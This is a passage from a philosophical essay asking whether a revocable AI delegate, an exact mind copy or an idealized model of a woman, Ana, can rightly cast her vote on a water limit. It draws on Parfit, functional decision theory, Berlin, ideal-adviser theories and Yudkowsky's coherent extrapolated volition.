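Pettit thinks all three are enough to keep a person from being under someone else's power. Elijah goes further and argues that if a people has reserve control over its state, the state's laws count as laws the people gives itself. He considers the objection that making a law is intentional, while reserve control involves no intention. He replies that the people do not make the laws, but they stand in the same moral relation to the lawmaking as if they had done it. He says his reasons for this are not conclusive.

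One can agree with Pettit and still doubt that Elijah's conclusion applies to Ana. A rider who could have turned the horse at any time is not at its mercy, but she did not necessarily choose the road. Ana's control may also come too late, since dismissing the model after the water vote stops it from casting her later votes but leaves the limit in force.

So a standing mandate that she can revoke makes Ana the author of the arrangement. She is also the author of the law in Hobbes's sense, because she has to answer for the vote and can't complain that her neighbours passed the limit without her authority. But she still never decided that there should be a limit.

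She could become more of an author of the law by giving the model instructions that settle most of the question, or by having it send her each proposal with its intended vote and wait for her approval. In the second case, she would be deciding on the law herself, so it would matter little whether the model had predicted her answer correctly.

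## If the model is an exact copy of you, is its choice yours?

An appointment can make Ana answerable for a model's vote, but the model still does the deciding. In COPY, somebody has duplicated Ana's whole mind, and the duplicate reads the proposal, remembers the last drought, worries about the orchard and votes yes. Ana never appointed the duplicate, so the vote is hers only if its choosing counts as her choosing.

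### Exactly alike, or one and the same

Two new coins from the same mint may be exactly alike, but they are still two coins. Philosophers call them qualitatively identical but not numerically identical. Ana and her copy are qualitatively identical at the moment of copying. They differ within seconds, because Ana is in her kitchen and the copy is running on a computer, so they notice different things.

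So the copy seems to be somebody else. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that this may matter less than we think. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines a teletransporter that scans a traveller's body on Earth, destroys it, and sends the scan to Mars, where another machine builds an exact replica out of new matter. The replica remembers stepping into the booth. Some people think the traveller has reached Mars, and others think he has died. In a second version, the Branch-Line Case, the scanner leaves the traveller alive on Earth, where he can talk to his replica. COPY resembles this second version, and hardly anyone would say that Ana has moved into the computer.

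Parfit's earlier article *Personal Identity* (1971) discusses a case from the philosopher David Wiggins. Surgeons divide a man's brain and put each half in a new body, and both resulting people have his character and seem to remember his life. Either he does not survive, or he survives as one of them or as both.

Noonan (2023), in *Fission, Self-Interest and Commonsense Ethics*, explains how this leads to Parfit's conclusion. If the surgeons had transplanted only one half and destroyed the other, most philosophers would agree that the man had survived. When they transplant both, the two people cannot both be him, and nothing favours one over the other, so it seems neither is. His survival would then depend on whether someone else exists. But it would be irrational for him to have one half destroyed just so that he would continue to exist, since he would gain nothing by it.

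Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is a relation he called R, rather than identity. The lecture notes *What Matters in Survival* define R as psychological connectedness and continuity with the right kind of cause. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an intention, and continuity consists of overlapping chains of those links. R can hold between one person and two others, even though one person can't be identical to two.

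### Does Relation R carry authority?

Even if the copy has everything that matters in Ana's survival, that does not give it a right to vote or otherwise act for her while she is alive. Parfit's thesis is about what people have reason to care about when they think of the future. If Ana were about to die, she might take comfort in the copy as she would in the thought of waking up tomorrow. But caring about someone's future doesn't give a right to act for them. Parents can't vote for a grown daughter, even if they care about her future as much as their own.

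Ana and the copy are each continuous with the woman who existed before the copying, but it is less clear that they are continuous with each other. *Fission, sameness, and survival* argues that, by Parfit's own definitions, R also holds between an original and a replica living at the same time. The paper treats this as a reason to think Parfit cannot coherently state his Branch-Line argument. If we accepted the result anyway, R would hold in both directions, and Ana's votes would be the copy's just as much as the copy's votes were hers.

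David Lewis instead held that two people were there all along, sharing one body until the operation separated them. Noonan, who defends this view, says that before the operation there is "no single chooser", and neither person can think "I" about himself alone. On this view, both Ana and her copy could claim the votes Ana cast before the copying, but each one's later votes would be hers alone.

Moyer (2007), in *The Paradox of Fission*, argues that our ordinary talk of persons allows one person to have two different futures. This view best supports counting the copy's choice as Ana's, since it might let us say that Ana voted yes at the computer. But it would be equally true that Ana was at home and did not vote, and we would still have to decide which future the assembly meant when it gave her a vote.

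### Can a copy promise on your behalf?

Philosophers call promising and consenting normative powers. By communicating the right intention, a person changes what she owes or what others may do to her. Casting a vote that makes a law is a similar power. Most discussion of fission and obligation concerns what someone did before dividing. *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age*, by Briggs and Nolan, lists questions such as whether the resulting people are responsible for the original person's acts and what happens to her debts.

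The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* describes the usual starting point as the principle that we may hold someone responsible for an action only if she is the person who performed it. Noonan describes how this principle could fail in a society where people often divide. If the courts punished only the original wrongdoer, criminals could escape punishment by splitting in two. Parfit's followers may therefore treat the principle as a rule of thumb that works because nobody actually divides.

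Suppose they are right, and Ana promised to help with a neighbour's harvest before she was copied. Then perhaps both she and the copy owe him help. But if the copy makes a promise the day after the copying, a rule that passes obligations from the original to her successors would not pass this one to Ana, because she is not the copy's successor.

Parfit's example about promising supports this answer. A young Russian socialist expects to inherit large estates and fears that he will lose his ideals. He signs a document giving the land to the peasants, which can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and makes her promise never to consent, even if he later asks her to. In middle age he does ask, and she refuses, which Parfit approves of. She thinks that she made her promise to the young man, and that the man now asking is a different self who cannot release her from it.

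Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, accepts for the sake of argument the two principles behind this verdict: only the person who received a promise can release the promisor, and nobody's promise can bind someone else. He objects that Parfit applies only the first. If the middle-aged man is a different self, the young man has given away another self's inheritance. Twenty years have probably made the wife a different self too, so she may no longer be bound by her promise, or even by her marriage vows.

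Beck is writing about successive selves, but the second principle applies even more clearly to two selves who live at the same time. If the copy promises that Ana will keep to 400 litres, it is promising on another person's behalf. Parfit allows a promise *to* someone and all her future selves, but Beck explains that no wording lets a promiser bind other selves. So the copy cannot commit Ana by saying "I and every other version of me".

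Consent seems to work the same way. If a surgeon asks an exact copy of Ana whether he may operate on her, and the copy agrees, he still may not operate while Ana herself is sitting in the waiting room.

Perhaps social practices could make a copy's choice binding on the original. Briggs and Nolan report a view, from David Braddon-Mitchell and Caroline West, that what counts as the same person depends partly on people's attitudes and partly on social practices about property and punishment. In one imaginary society, people regard teletransportation as death, while in another they regard it as a convenient way to travel. We might add a third, in which copies routinely sign for one another. If Ana had grown up there and accepted the practice, the copy's yes might bind her, but partly because of her own attitude to what copies do. In COPY, she has not accepted such a practice.

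### One decision in two places

The best argument for counting the copy's vote as Ana's rests on what a decision is, not on who the copy is. If two working calculators add 6288 and 1048, both show 7336, but they have found only one answer. Perhaps Ana's decision about water is similarly the answer that her way of thinking gives to a certain question. If so, Ana and the copy make one decision in two places, and the officials merely collected it from the computer instead of from Ana in her kitchen.

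This idea resembles functional decision theory, or FDT. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) argue that a rational agent should ask which output of her decision procedure would have the best results, not which physical act would. They illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins, who know they reason in the same way but cannot communicate. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

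Under causal decision theory, a standard rival, an agent should consider only what her act would cause. Let *p* be the probability that the twin cooperates. On average, cooperating is then worth $1,000,000*p* and defecting is worth $1,000,000*p* + $1,000. Since her act can't affect *p*, she gains $1,000 by defecting whatever *p* is. Both twins see this, so both defect and each gets $1,000.

Someone who follows FDT notices that her twin is going through the same reasoning. If it ends in cooperation, both cooperate, and if it ends in defection, both defect. So she is choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,000, and she cooperates. Yudkowsky and Soares use types and tokens to explain how FDT differs from causal decision theory. If the word "water" is written twice on a page, there is one type and two tokens. A follower of causal decision theory imagines changing the token, her own act, whereas a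 follower of FDT imagines changing the type.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) expresses this with a causal diagram that has separate variables for an agent's action and for the rule that produces it. The agent calculates her expected utility for each possible rule, written E[*U* | do(*D̃* = *d̃*)], where *U* is her utility, *D̃* is the rule, and "do" means setting the rule rather than observing it. The paper's slogan for functional decision theory (FDT) is "Choose the way you would like all instances of your decision function to behave." In a physical diagram, one twin's rule has no effect on the other's. The twin's choice changes with the agent's rule only if logical dependence counts as a kind of causation, and the paper notes that this would require a formal theory of logical causality.

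If Ana's decision is the type, then the copy's yes and the yes she would have given in person are the same decision. This argument fits COPY better than FORECAST, because a statistical program might predict Ana's vote from the records of people like her without reproducing any of her reasoning. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill describes a predictor who relies on Scots tending to choose one way and the English another, and argues that FDT would most naturally treat such a match as a mere correlation. Yudkowsky and Soares do treat a predictor's accurate mental representation of the agent as a kind of twin, so a detailed enough simulation in FORECAST might count as one.

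### Does a theory of how to choose show who has chosen?

Many philosophers reject FDT. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz considers a prisoner, Twinky, and her clone, neither of whom cares about the other. If both confess, each gets five years, and if both stay silent, each gets one. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten. Schwarz thinks Twinky should confess, although he admits that pairs who stay silent do better.

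He gives another explanation of why it might be rational to cooperate. If Twinky cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own, she should compare their total prison time. If the clone stays silent, the total is two years if Twinky stays silent too and ten if she confesses. If the clone confesses, the total is ten either way. So silence is never worse and sometimes better. This explanation treats the two prisoners as separate people who make their own decisions, one of whom happens to care about the other.

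MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about whether two machines are running the same procedure. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. If the sign means the same thing there as it does here, the two calculators compute different functions, but if it means the opposite, they compute the same one. He thinks nothing in the machines settles which description is right. This problem is less serious for a perfect duplicate of Ana's mind, because we would naturally read its outputs as we read hers, but it suggests that whether a machine makes "the same decision" as a person depends partly on how we interpret the machine.

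Even if FDT is right, it may not help the officials, because it is a theory about what someone should take into account when she chooses. It implies that Twinky should expect her clone's choice to match hers, but not that the clone's choice is Twinky's act. The slogan refers to several "instances" of one function, and the theory has no account of which instance owns the result. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares say they speak of a shared logical object only to simplify their explanation and take no position on what computations ultimately are.

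Schwarz's discussion page mentions an example from the philosopher John Leslie. If you have a perfect clone and you kill a bird with a stone, you ensure that your clone does the same. We could accept this and still say that each of you threw one stone and killed one bird.

Voting raises the same point. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT agents form successful voting coalitions, presumably because each votes as if she were settling how everyone who reasons like her will vote. But if a thousand citizens reasoned this way, nobody would suggest that officials could collect one ballot and count it a thousand times.

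People who are not copies of each other can also share a procedure. Schwarz imagines a man deciding whether to have children, who believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If shared reasoning made their decisions one decision, the father's choice to have him would also be the son's own choice. A defender could reply that Ana's procedure includes her beliefs and wishes, which only an exact copy shares. But the copy's beliefs begin to differ from hers as soon as it notices where it is.

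COPY itself has a simpler difficulty. Both twins in the prisoner's dilemma are thinking about what to do, but Ana is at home and has never heard of the proposal. Her way of thinking has dealt with the question only once, in the computer, so this is not one decision made in two places. Similarly, a calculator in a drawer has not added 6288 and 1048, although it would show 7336 if someone pressed the keys. If Ana had also considered the limit and decided in favour of it, the decision would have been made in both places, but she would then have made up her own mind and would not need the copy's agreement.

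### A second person with a say of her own

If the copy thinks and chooses as Ana does, it is hard to deny that it is a person. It then has its own claim to personal sovereignty, meaning the last word on matters that are its to decide. Treating its vote as Ana's would deprive Ana of her say and make the copy work for her without its agreement.

In *The Ethics of Personalised Digital Duplicates* (2024), John Danaher and Sven Nyholm propose conditions under which it is permissible to make and use partial recreations of real people. The conditions include informed consent, openness with the people who deal with the duplicate, and no reason to think that the person's real presence is required. COPY fails the consent condition, and Rousseau would say that it fails the presence condition too. With an exact copy, it is also unclear whose consent matters. Ana might agree beforehand, and the copy would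 remember agreeing, but once it found itself in the computer it might reasonably want to withdraw.

The number of votes would also be a problem. Briggs and Nolan imagine six people sharing a pie, one of whom is due to be divided into a hundred people next week. If Lewis is right that all hundred are already there, and a slice given to her makes a hundred people happy, she can argue that she should have the whole pie. An eighth voter who shares all Ana's opinions would make a similar trick possible in the assembly. Treating all her copies as one voter would prevent this, which is a practical advantage of the idea that they make only one decision. But this rule would not tell us which of them should cast the vote.

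The first objection is weaker if the copy exists only for one vote. Suppose officials make it while Ana is asleep and delete it once it has voted. Then there is only one Ana both when she falls asleep and when she wakes.

Parfit mentions sleeping pills that leave people awake for a while but unable to remember the last part of that time afterwards. Suppose Ana takes such a pill, votes in person half an hour later, and has forgotten it the next day. She has still voted, and her neighbours can hold her to it. For someone who agrees with Parfit, the deleted copy is very similar. In both cases, someone with Ana's memories and character voted late in the evening, and the woman who wakes up remembers everything up to a certain point but not the vote. It is difficult to count one vote as hers but not the other without giving some weight to which body voted.

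This is probably the best version of COPY for the officials. But the woman who took the pill chose to go to the vote, whereas the officials started the copy without asking anyone. The copy would also have its own interests during its short life. It remembers an orchard and expects to go back to it, so it would presumably object to being deleted.

### Does the copy live under the law?

Rousseau's citizens obey the laws they make, and the members of Kant's realm of ends are subject to the laws they give. Ana's copy makes the law but is not subject to it. Although it remembers watering the trees, it will never draw any water, so only Ana has to live with the limit after the vote.

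This may also affect how the copy votes. If it knows that it is a copy, it knows that it is restricting someone else's water. It may then be more generous to the neighbours than Ana would be, or more protective of her than she is of herself, so its vote might not match hers. If it does not know, it votes as Ana would, but only because it wrongly believes that the limit will apply to it. We can avoid the dilemma by supposing that the copy cares about Ana exactly as she cares about herself, but it would still be giving a law to someone it cares about, not to itself.

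Suppose instead that the copy has a body and moves into Ana's house, where it drinks the same water under the same limit. It must now obey the law it makes, as Rousseau required. But it would then be an ordinary resident voting on its own water supply, and this would not show that Ana had voted. Since each household has one vote, the two of them could agree that either may cast it for the household, as a married couple might. If they had never discussed it, Ana could complain that her housemate had used their vote without asking, and their being exactly alike would not justify that.

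### Finding out and making up one's mind

In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), the American philosopher Richard Moran contrasts two ways of answering a question about oneself. A person can look for evidence of what she thinks or is likely to do, as a psychologist studying her would, or she can deliberate. Asked whether she believes it will rain, she normally looks at the sky rather than at her past behaviour, and by deciding whether it will rain, she settles what she believes. Similarly, Ana normally answers "Will you vote for the limit?" by thinking about the limit.

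Moran discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to stop. At the table, the gambler can treat his resolution as a fact about himself and ask how likely he is to keep it. But treating it as evidence does not keep him from playing. He has to resolve again, for the same reasons as before.

When the officials tell Ana that her copy voted yes, they give her excellent evidence about what she would decide, but they have not decided for her, and she can still ask whether the limit is a good idea. This is clear in an example from MacAskill. You must take one of two boxes, and taking the right one costs $100. A predictor simulated you and put a bomb in the left box if the simulation took the right one. The predictor's note says that your simulation took the right box, so there is a bomb in the left. FDT tells you to take the left box anyway, because if your decision procedure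 had chosen it, the simulation would have taken it too and there would be no bomb. MacAskill objects to FDT for this reason, since he thinks you should obviously pay the $100. Whether he or FDT is right, you still have to choose a box, even though a simulation of you has already chosen.

The copy could also explain its reasons to Ana, who would probably find them unusually easy to follow and might come to agree. She would then be deliberating for herself, much as Wolff's mathematician accepts a colleague's proof after working through it, but the law would already have passed.

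Moran's contrast does not settle whose vote it was, however. The woman who took the sleeping pill also learns about her vote the next day as a fact about herself, and it was still hers. The contrast shows that Ana has not made up her mind by hearing about the copy. The officials could accept this and say that she made up her mind in the computer, so we still need to know whether the copy was Ana.

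They would have a better answer if the copy later merged with her. Suppose a machine combines the two minds, and the resulting woman remembers both a quiet afternoon at home and an afternoon spent thinking about the limit and voting for it. She no longer has to be told about the vote, because she remembers her own reasons for it. She also continues from the copy in the way that mattered for promises, so it would be natural for her to answer for what it did.

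But the merged woman would also be responsible for what Ana did that afternoon. *Love and Fission* discusses Voq and Ash from *Star Trek: Discovery*, who seem to become one person. The survivor should be faithful to L'Rell as Voq and to Michael as Ash, and he cannot be constant to both if he loves only one of them. Suppose Ana had told a neighbour that afternoon that she would never accept a limit on her water. The merged woman would remember both making that promise and voting for the law, and she would have to decide which to stand by.

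## Can an improved version of you make laws for you?

In IMPROVED, the officials deliberately model Ana with more knowledge and more time than she has, so the model, unlike an exact copy, may vote differently from her. Suppose Ana would vote no because she believes that the source fills up again every winter. Reports she never read show that it no longer does. The model has read them and votes yes. When Ana complains, the officials tell her that yes was her real answer, since she would have given it if she had known the facts.

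### The "real" self

In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, a lecture first given at Oxford in 1958, Berlin (1969) warned that the wish to be one's own master can end up justifying tyranny. Someone who controls his passions seems to have two selves, one that rules and one that obeys. People may call the ruling self his "real" self and identify it with reason, or with something larger than he is, such as a church or a nation. Anyone who claims to know what the real self wants can then ignore what he says he wants, and even torture him on behalf of that self.

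Berlin accepted that it can be right to force people towards a goal, such as justice or public health, that they would pursue themselves if they were more enlightened. But he objected to the claim that they have therefore already chosen it. He called this a "monstrous impersonation" because it equates "what X would choose if he were something he is not" with what X actually chooses. Ana's neighbours may be justified in limiting her water against her will when the source is running dry. But if they add that nobody is forcing her, since she willed the limit herself, they leave her with no way to object, because they can dismiss anything she says against it as not coming from her real self.

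Berlin thought that even Kant had left room for this, because Kant judged laws by what people would approve as rational beings. A ruler can't consult everybody, so he consults his own reason, assumes that all rational people would agree with him, and concludes that anyone who disagrees needs correcting. Berlin found this conclusion in the German philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte, who held that the state may compel people now because they will understand its reasons later.

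An accurate model removes part of Berlin's worry. The rulers he described made up the real selves they spoke for, so those selves always agreed with them, whereas officials who run a model of Ana might get an answer they dislike. But somebody still has to decide what counts as an improvement to Ana, and officials who want her approval could choose improvements that produce it. They need a way to decide what counts as an improvement that does not just reflect their own opinions.

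### What would a better-informed Ana want for her?

Philosophers have tried to explain what is good for a person by describing an improved version of her. On an ideal-adviser theory, what is good for someone, or what she has reason to do, depends on what a better-informed and more rational version of her would want for her.

In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton imagines a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. He does not realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. Railton then imagines Lonnie-Plus, who is Lonnie with full knowledge of his body and situation. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids.

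Lonnie-Plus is choosing a drink for Lonnie, not for himself. Michael Smith shows why this matters in *Internal Reasons* (1995), with an example from Gary Watson. A squash player has lost badly and is so angry that he wants to hit his opponent with the racket. A perfectly rational version of him would walk over and shake the winner's hand. But if the real player walked over, he would lose control and hit the winner. So the rational version would advise him to leave the court instead.

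Officials who run an improved model of Ana must also choose whether to have her vote for herself or advise Ana. The improved Ana has studied irrigation and might manage on 300 litres a day, so she might accept a limit that low if she votes for herself. As an adviser, she would remember that Ana still waters her trees with a hose and needs 400 litres.

Smith also thinks that fully rational people would all agree about what to do in any given situation. If so, Ana's fully rational self speaks for her no more than anyone else's does. Looking for Ana's law in Kant's shared reason raised the same problem. Railton's advisers can disagree, because each starts from a particular person. But neither philosopher was describing consent. Lonnie-Plus may be able to determine which drink would be good for Lonnie, but it does not follow that Lonnie has agreed to drink it.

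### Can anyone be fully informed?

Critics of these theories doubt that there is a fact about what a fully informed person would want. In *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), J. David Velleman responded to Richard Brandt's view that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Velleman argued that we can present the same facts in different words, pictures or comparisons, which may move the same person in different directions. One accurate report might state that the water level has dropped by two metres in ten years, and another accurate one might show photographs of dry wells. If Ana would vote no after reading the figures and yes after seeing the photographs, there is no single answer to what she would want if she knew the facts.

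David Sobel raised a different problem in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). An adviser who compares ways of living has to know what each one is like, but some depend partly on not knowing about the others. Someone who remembers a hundred other lives can't experience Amish life as a person who has never learned what the rest of society offers does. The adviser might live each life in turn and forget it before starting the next. But she would eventually have to remember them all together, and Sobel doubts that she could then compare them properly.

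Connie Rosati argues in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that people learn what a life is like through their own character, and nobody can have every character at once. She also asks why the actual person should defer to an improved version who has changed so thoroughly.

These objections matter less for a single vote on a water limit. Ana can learn that the source is no longer refilling by reading a few reports, without comparing whole lives or having anything close to full information. But the limit may also decide whether she keeps her orchard. The improved Ana could read about people who gave theirs up, but she would not know what giving up her own would be like. Only an Ana who had done it would know, and she might no longer miss the trees.

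### Why improve her at all?

David Enoch asks in *Why Idealize?* (2005) what justifies consulting improved versions of people. You have good reason to check the time on a working watch in good light, because the time does not depend on how the watch looks to you, and good conditions help you find it out. Someone who thinks that things are valuable only because we would want them cannot give this reason, since on that view there is no independent value for better conditions to reveal. Enoch thinks that such theorists bring in improved versions mainly to avoid implausible results. Sobel replied in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) that information matters because people want things for what they are really like, and so need to know what they are like.

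Part of Ana's question is like telling the time. Whether the source fills up in winter doesn't depend on her attitudes, and the reports help her find out, as good light helps someone read a watch. This is harder to say about whether her orchard matters more than a neighbour's vegetables. Enoch believes there are independent facts about value. If he is right, a better-informed Ana might be better at finding them, but a well-informed stranger might be too.

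### Coherent extrapolated volition

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied the same idea to all of humanity. He wanted to decide what goal people should give a future AI far more powerful than themselves. He thought programming in a few moral principles would be a disaster, because the AI would disregard everything its programmers had left out.

His explanation starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it. It is really in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but Yudkowsky says that his "volition" is box B. The coherent extrapolated volition of humankind is what we would wish for under certain conditions:

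- If we "knew more". This corrects mistakes like Fred's.
- If we "thought faster". Someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might see a much simpler way after another week of thought.
- If we "were more the people we wished we were". Fred wants to kill Steve because he hates him, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow it. With less hatred, he would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of Fred's volition.
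- If we "had grown up farther together". People change through contact with others, so the process should not predict what each of us would become alone in a padded cell.
- Where the predictions converge. If our future depends on decisions we have not made yet, the AI should keep the options open and wait for us.
- Where our wishes support each other. This is not a simple majority vote, because a strong and clear preference of 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused preference of 60%.
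- Extrapolated "as we wish that extrapolated". People's own views about which of their desires should count affect the result.
- Interpreted "as we wish that interpreted". The process can rewrite itself or replace itself with something else.

Yudkowsky also used "distance" to describe how far a result is from the person it started with. At a short distance, she would readily agree with the result if somebody explained it to her. At a medium distance, she would need a long education before it seemed obvious. At a long distance, she would find it incomprehensible. Ana's mistake about the winter is a short-distance case, like Fred's about the boxes.

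### A way to start, not a ruler

Yudkowsky called this process an "initial dynamic". Its purpose was to find out what arrangement humanity wanted, not to govern people indefinitely. The answer might be a legislature, a constitution, a different kind of AI, or none of these. Programmers would then only have to design a starting point good enough to correct itself. He refused to add a list of inalienable rights because he expected to get some of them wrong, but he admitted that without one, a majority might vote to disenfranchise everyone else.

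He also denied that the result would have any moral authority or oblige him to change his mind if it conflicted with his views. He wanted to make his own decisions so that he could "grow up and vote." He expected people to vote directly once they were wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions.

One of his safeguards was that if the predictions were too chaotic, the AI should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess. Another was that a prediction of regret should stop something more easily than a prediction of approval should start it, although he decided while writing that this rule might not belong in the starting process. The programmers could turn the system off but not steer it. They might also appoint a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He had not decided whether a judge was necessary, and he thought a judge's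 horror might not mean that anything had gone wrong, since many people in 1800 would have been horrified by the year 2000, partly because of changes we are glad of.

Yudkowsky set a stricter rule for people dealing with one another. He thought they should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily accept, because people are bad at it and too fond of running other people's lives. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", and nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's volition while Fred protests. Yudkowsky said different precautions apply to an extremely powerful AI. The officials in IMPROVED are much more like the politician, even though they run a program, because they chose the program and entered its answer.

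The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the proposal in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a case of indirect normativity, which the reference page *Indirect normativity* defines as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for instance by what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. Bostrom asked whose wishes the process should start from. He also considered telling the AI to do whatever is morally right, or to follow humanity's extrapolated wishes only among the options that morality permits. Whichever goal the designers choose, they must also decide whether people should review the AI's plans before it carries them out.

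### Better informed and less like her

The AI researcher Paul Christiano tried to make such a goal mathematically precise in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). As the blog post *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* describes it, his method takes a mathematical model of one human brain and puts it in an environment where it can think for centuries about what is good. The AI's goal is whatever the brain eventually decides on. This is like defining a number as the count of all the primes below some enormous limit. The definition picks out exactly one number, and a powerful AI might be able to estimate it even though nobody can work it out. Christiano claimed only that his was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, not that he had solved the problem of controlling AI.

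We could define Ana's improved vote in the same way, as the answer her brain would give after five hundred years of thought. The definition would be exact, but the being who gave the answer would have spent far longer thinking in that environment than Ana had spent in the valley. Unless she had company there, the environment would also be rather like the padded cell Yudkowsky wanted to avoid.

In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) examines the view, which had long attracted him, that a thing is valuable for you if an idealized version of you would value it. If "idealized" means fully informed, he suggests, that version of him might need a brain the size of a galaxy, so he calls it "galaxy Joe". In his thought experiment, galaxy Joe shows him its ideal world, which is full of tiny mirrors flashing patterns of light, but cannot explain to him what is good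 about it. Carlsmith can create either that world or a field of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe warns him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether galaxy Joe sees something precious that he is missing or has simply become an alien.

Smaller changes raise the same doubt. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who learns that a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods, would turn him into an egoist. It is unclear whether an improved version of him should have read it. If his present views decide, he may be torn about the answer, and he could never be mistaken about what counts as an improvement. If his improved views decide, we have to know which version is the improved one before we can consult its views. Carlsmith compares this to telling people who disagree about which voting procedure is best to settle the matter by using the best one.

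Each change to the model of Ana gives the officials more reason to trust its vote but less reason to call the vote hers. A model that knows the source isn't refilling is still very much like her. If she cares above all about the valley surviving, its vote may even serve her non-alienation better than her own would. After a year of study, the model is a better judge of water policy, but it has opinions and habits that she lacks. If the officials also remove her grudge against one neighbour and her excessive love of the orchard, the model's vote may be fairer than hers, but the orchard is much of why the limit matters to her.

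Accuracy can't make up for this. In FORECAST, anyone could check the model by asking Ana. In IMPROVED, an accurate model matches a better-educated Ana who doesn't exist, and the only way to check it would be to give the real Ana that education and see what she said.

The officials might reply that people change all the time, and nobody thinks Ana becomes someone else by learning things. That is true, but when she learns things herself, she lives through the changes and can resist some of them. Even if the model predicts exactly how she will vote in ten years, her future votes do not count today. Carlsmith similarly concludes that we cannot keep trying forever to approximate the people we would become under ideal conditions, and that we have to create ourselves, often here and now.

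### Two orders of learning

The improved Ana has two reports to read. One is a survey of the source, which will fail within six years if the households go on as they are. The other describes a nearby valley that adopted a similar limit. Its source recovered, but most of the orchards died and two families left.

Suppose the model reads the survey first. It comes to see the water as a shared supply that all seven households are using up, and it starts asking what they owe one another. When it gets to the other valley, it regards the dead orchards as a sad but fair sacrifice for keeping the water, so it votes yes.

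Suppose it reads about the other valley first. It comes to think that the important thing is for seven families to stay on their land, and it considers what might drive them out. When it gets to the survey, it concludes that the households should pay for a large storage tank together, even though that would cost more than a limit, so it votes no.

Both versions of Ana have read the same pages and had the same time to think, and neither has made a mistake in its facts or reasoning. They disagree because the report each one read first shaped what it looked for in the other. Nothing in Ana's present character shows which reading order is right. Yudkowsky noticed something similar about Fred, his example of a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI. Fred would need years of study before he could say how to build one, and Yudkowsky thought he would probably build different AIs if his life went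 slightly differently.

So there may be no single answer that Ana would have given with more knowledge and time, although the example assumed there was. Officials who choose the order of the reports are choosing the vote. They could try a hundred orders and go with the majority, but that would be a poll of women Ana might have become, and someone would have to decide that a majority of them was enough. A better solution, which follows from Yudkowsky's clause about convergence, is to leave the decision to Ana.

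Whatever the order, the model learns that the source no longer fills up in winter, so the two versions agree on that and neither would vote no for Ana's reason. Carlsmith expects partial agreement of this kind even if our possible improved selves never agree on everything. The officials can tell Ana about her mistake without knowing how she would vote after correcting it.

### Advising, proposing and enacting

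If the improved Ana only gives advice, Berlin's objection does not apply, because nobody claims that Ana has chosen anything. Enoch's challenge does not apply either, since Ana can treat the model as a friend who has read the reports, without having to believe that its verdict makes the limit good. Velleman's point still matters, because the model has to choose its words and would know better than anyone which ones would persuade her. She could reduce this risk by listening to both versions.

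Yudkowsky also thought that an extrapolated volition would harm people if it argued with them or even showed them its reasoning, because people should work out their own philosophy. Someone who always asked her volition what to do might lose every other way of answering questions, and her volition would then have nothing to extrapolate from. This would be a serious danger if Ana consulted the model about everything, but it is a small one if she consults it about one vote.

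The improved Ana could instead propose a vote that takes effect only if Ana approves it. Like Rousseau's Lawgiver, it could then draft but not legislate. This meets Berlin's objection as long as Ana is free to refuse. But under the law of agency, ratification requires her to know the material facts. At a short distance, she can look at the survey, see the point and approve. At a medium distance, she would have to study for months, and by then she would have most of the model's advantages and could simply vote herself. At a long distance, she could never understand the reasons, so she would be trusting the model rather than judging the law. The proposal also depends on the order in which the model learns things, so whoever picks the version that drafts it decides whether Ana is asked to approve a limit or a tank.

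Under the unanimity rule, a no vote lets everyone keep pumping from a failing source. Allowing the improved Ana only to say no is therefore not the cautious choice here, even if, as Yudkowsky holds, warnings should count for more than approvals. The model's objection would do more good as a reason to ask Ana again, with the reports in front of her.

In IMPROVED, the model enacts the law, and all the objections apply. The officials choose which reports the model sees, how they are presented and in what order, and they turn those choices into law without giving Ana a chance to correct them. They can explain why the vote is likely to be wise but not why it is hers, and when they call it her real answer, they do what Berlin described. An emergency might justify acting without her, as it might if she were at sea, but the officials had plenty of time to tell her about the reports before the vote.

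Ana could also appoint an improved version of herself. Carlsmith allows that hypothetical selves can have authority over us if we choose to give it to them. She would then have to answer for the vote, as in MANDATE, but would find this model harder to supervise than one that voted as she would. Its job is to disagree with her whenever it knows better, so if it voted for something she disliked, she could not tell whether it had made a mistake until she learned what it knew.

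## When many people make a law together, what would each lose if models voted for them?

Suppose a thousand households share the source instead of seven, and a proposal passes if more than half of them vote yes. Officials run an accurate model of every voter without asking anyone. The models pass the water limit by 612 votes to 388, the same result the residents would have produced in person. Ana's model is one of the 612 that vote yes.

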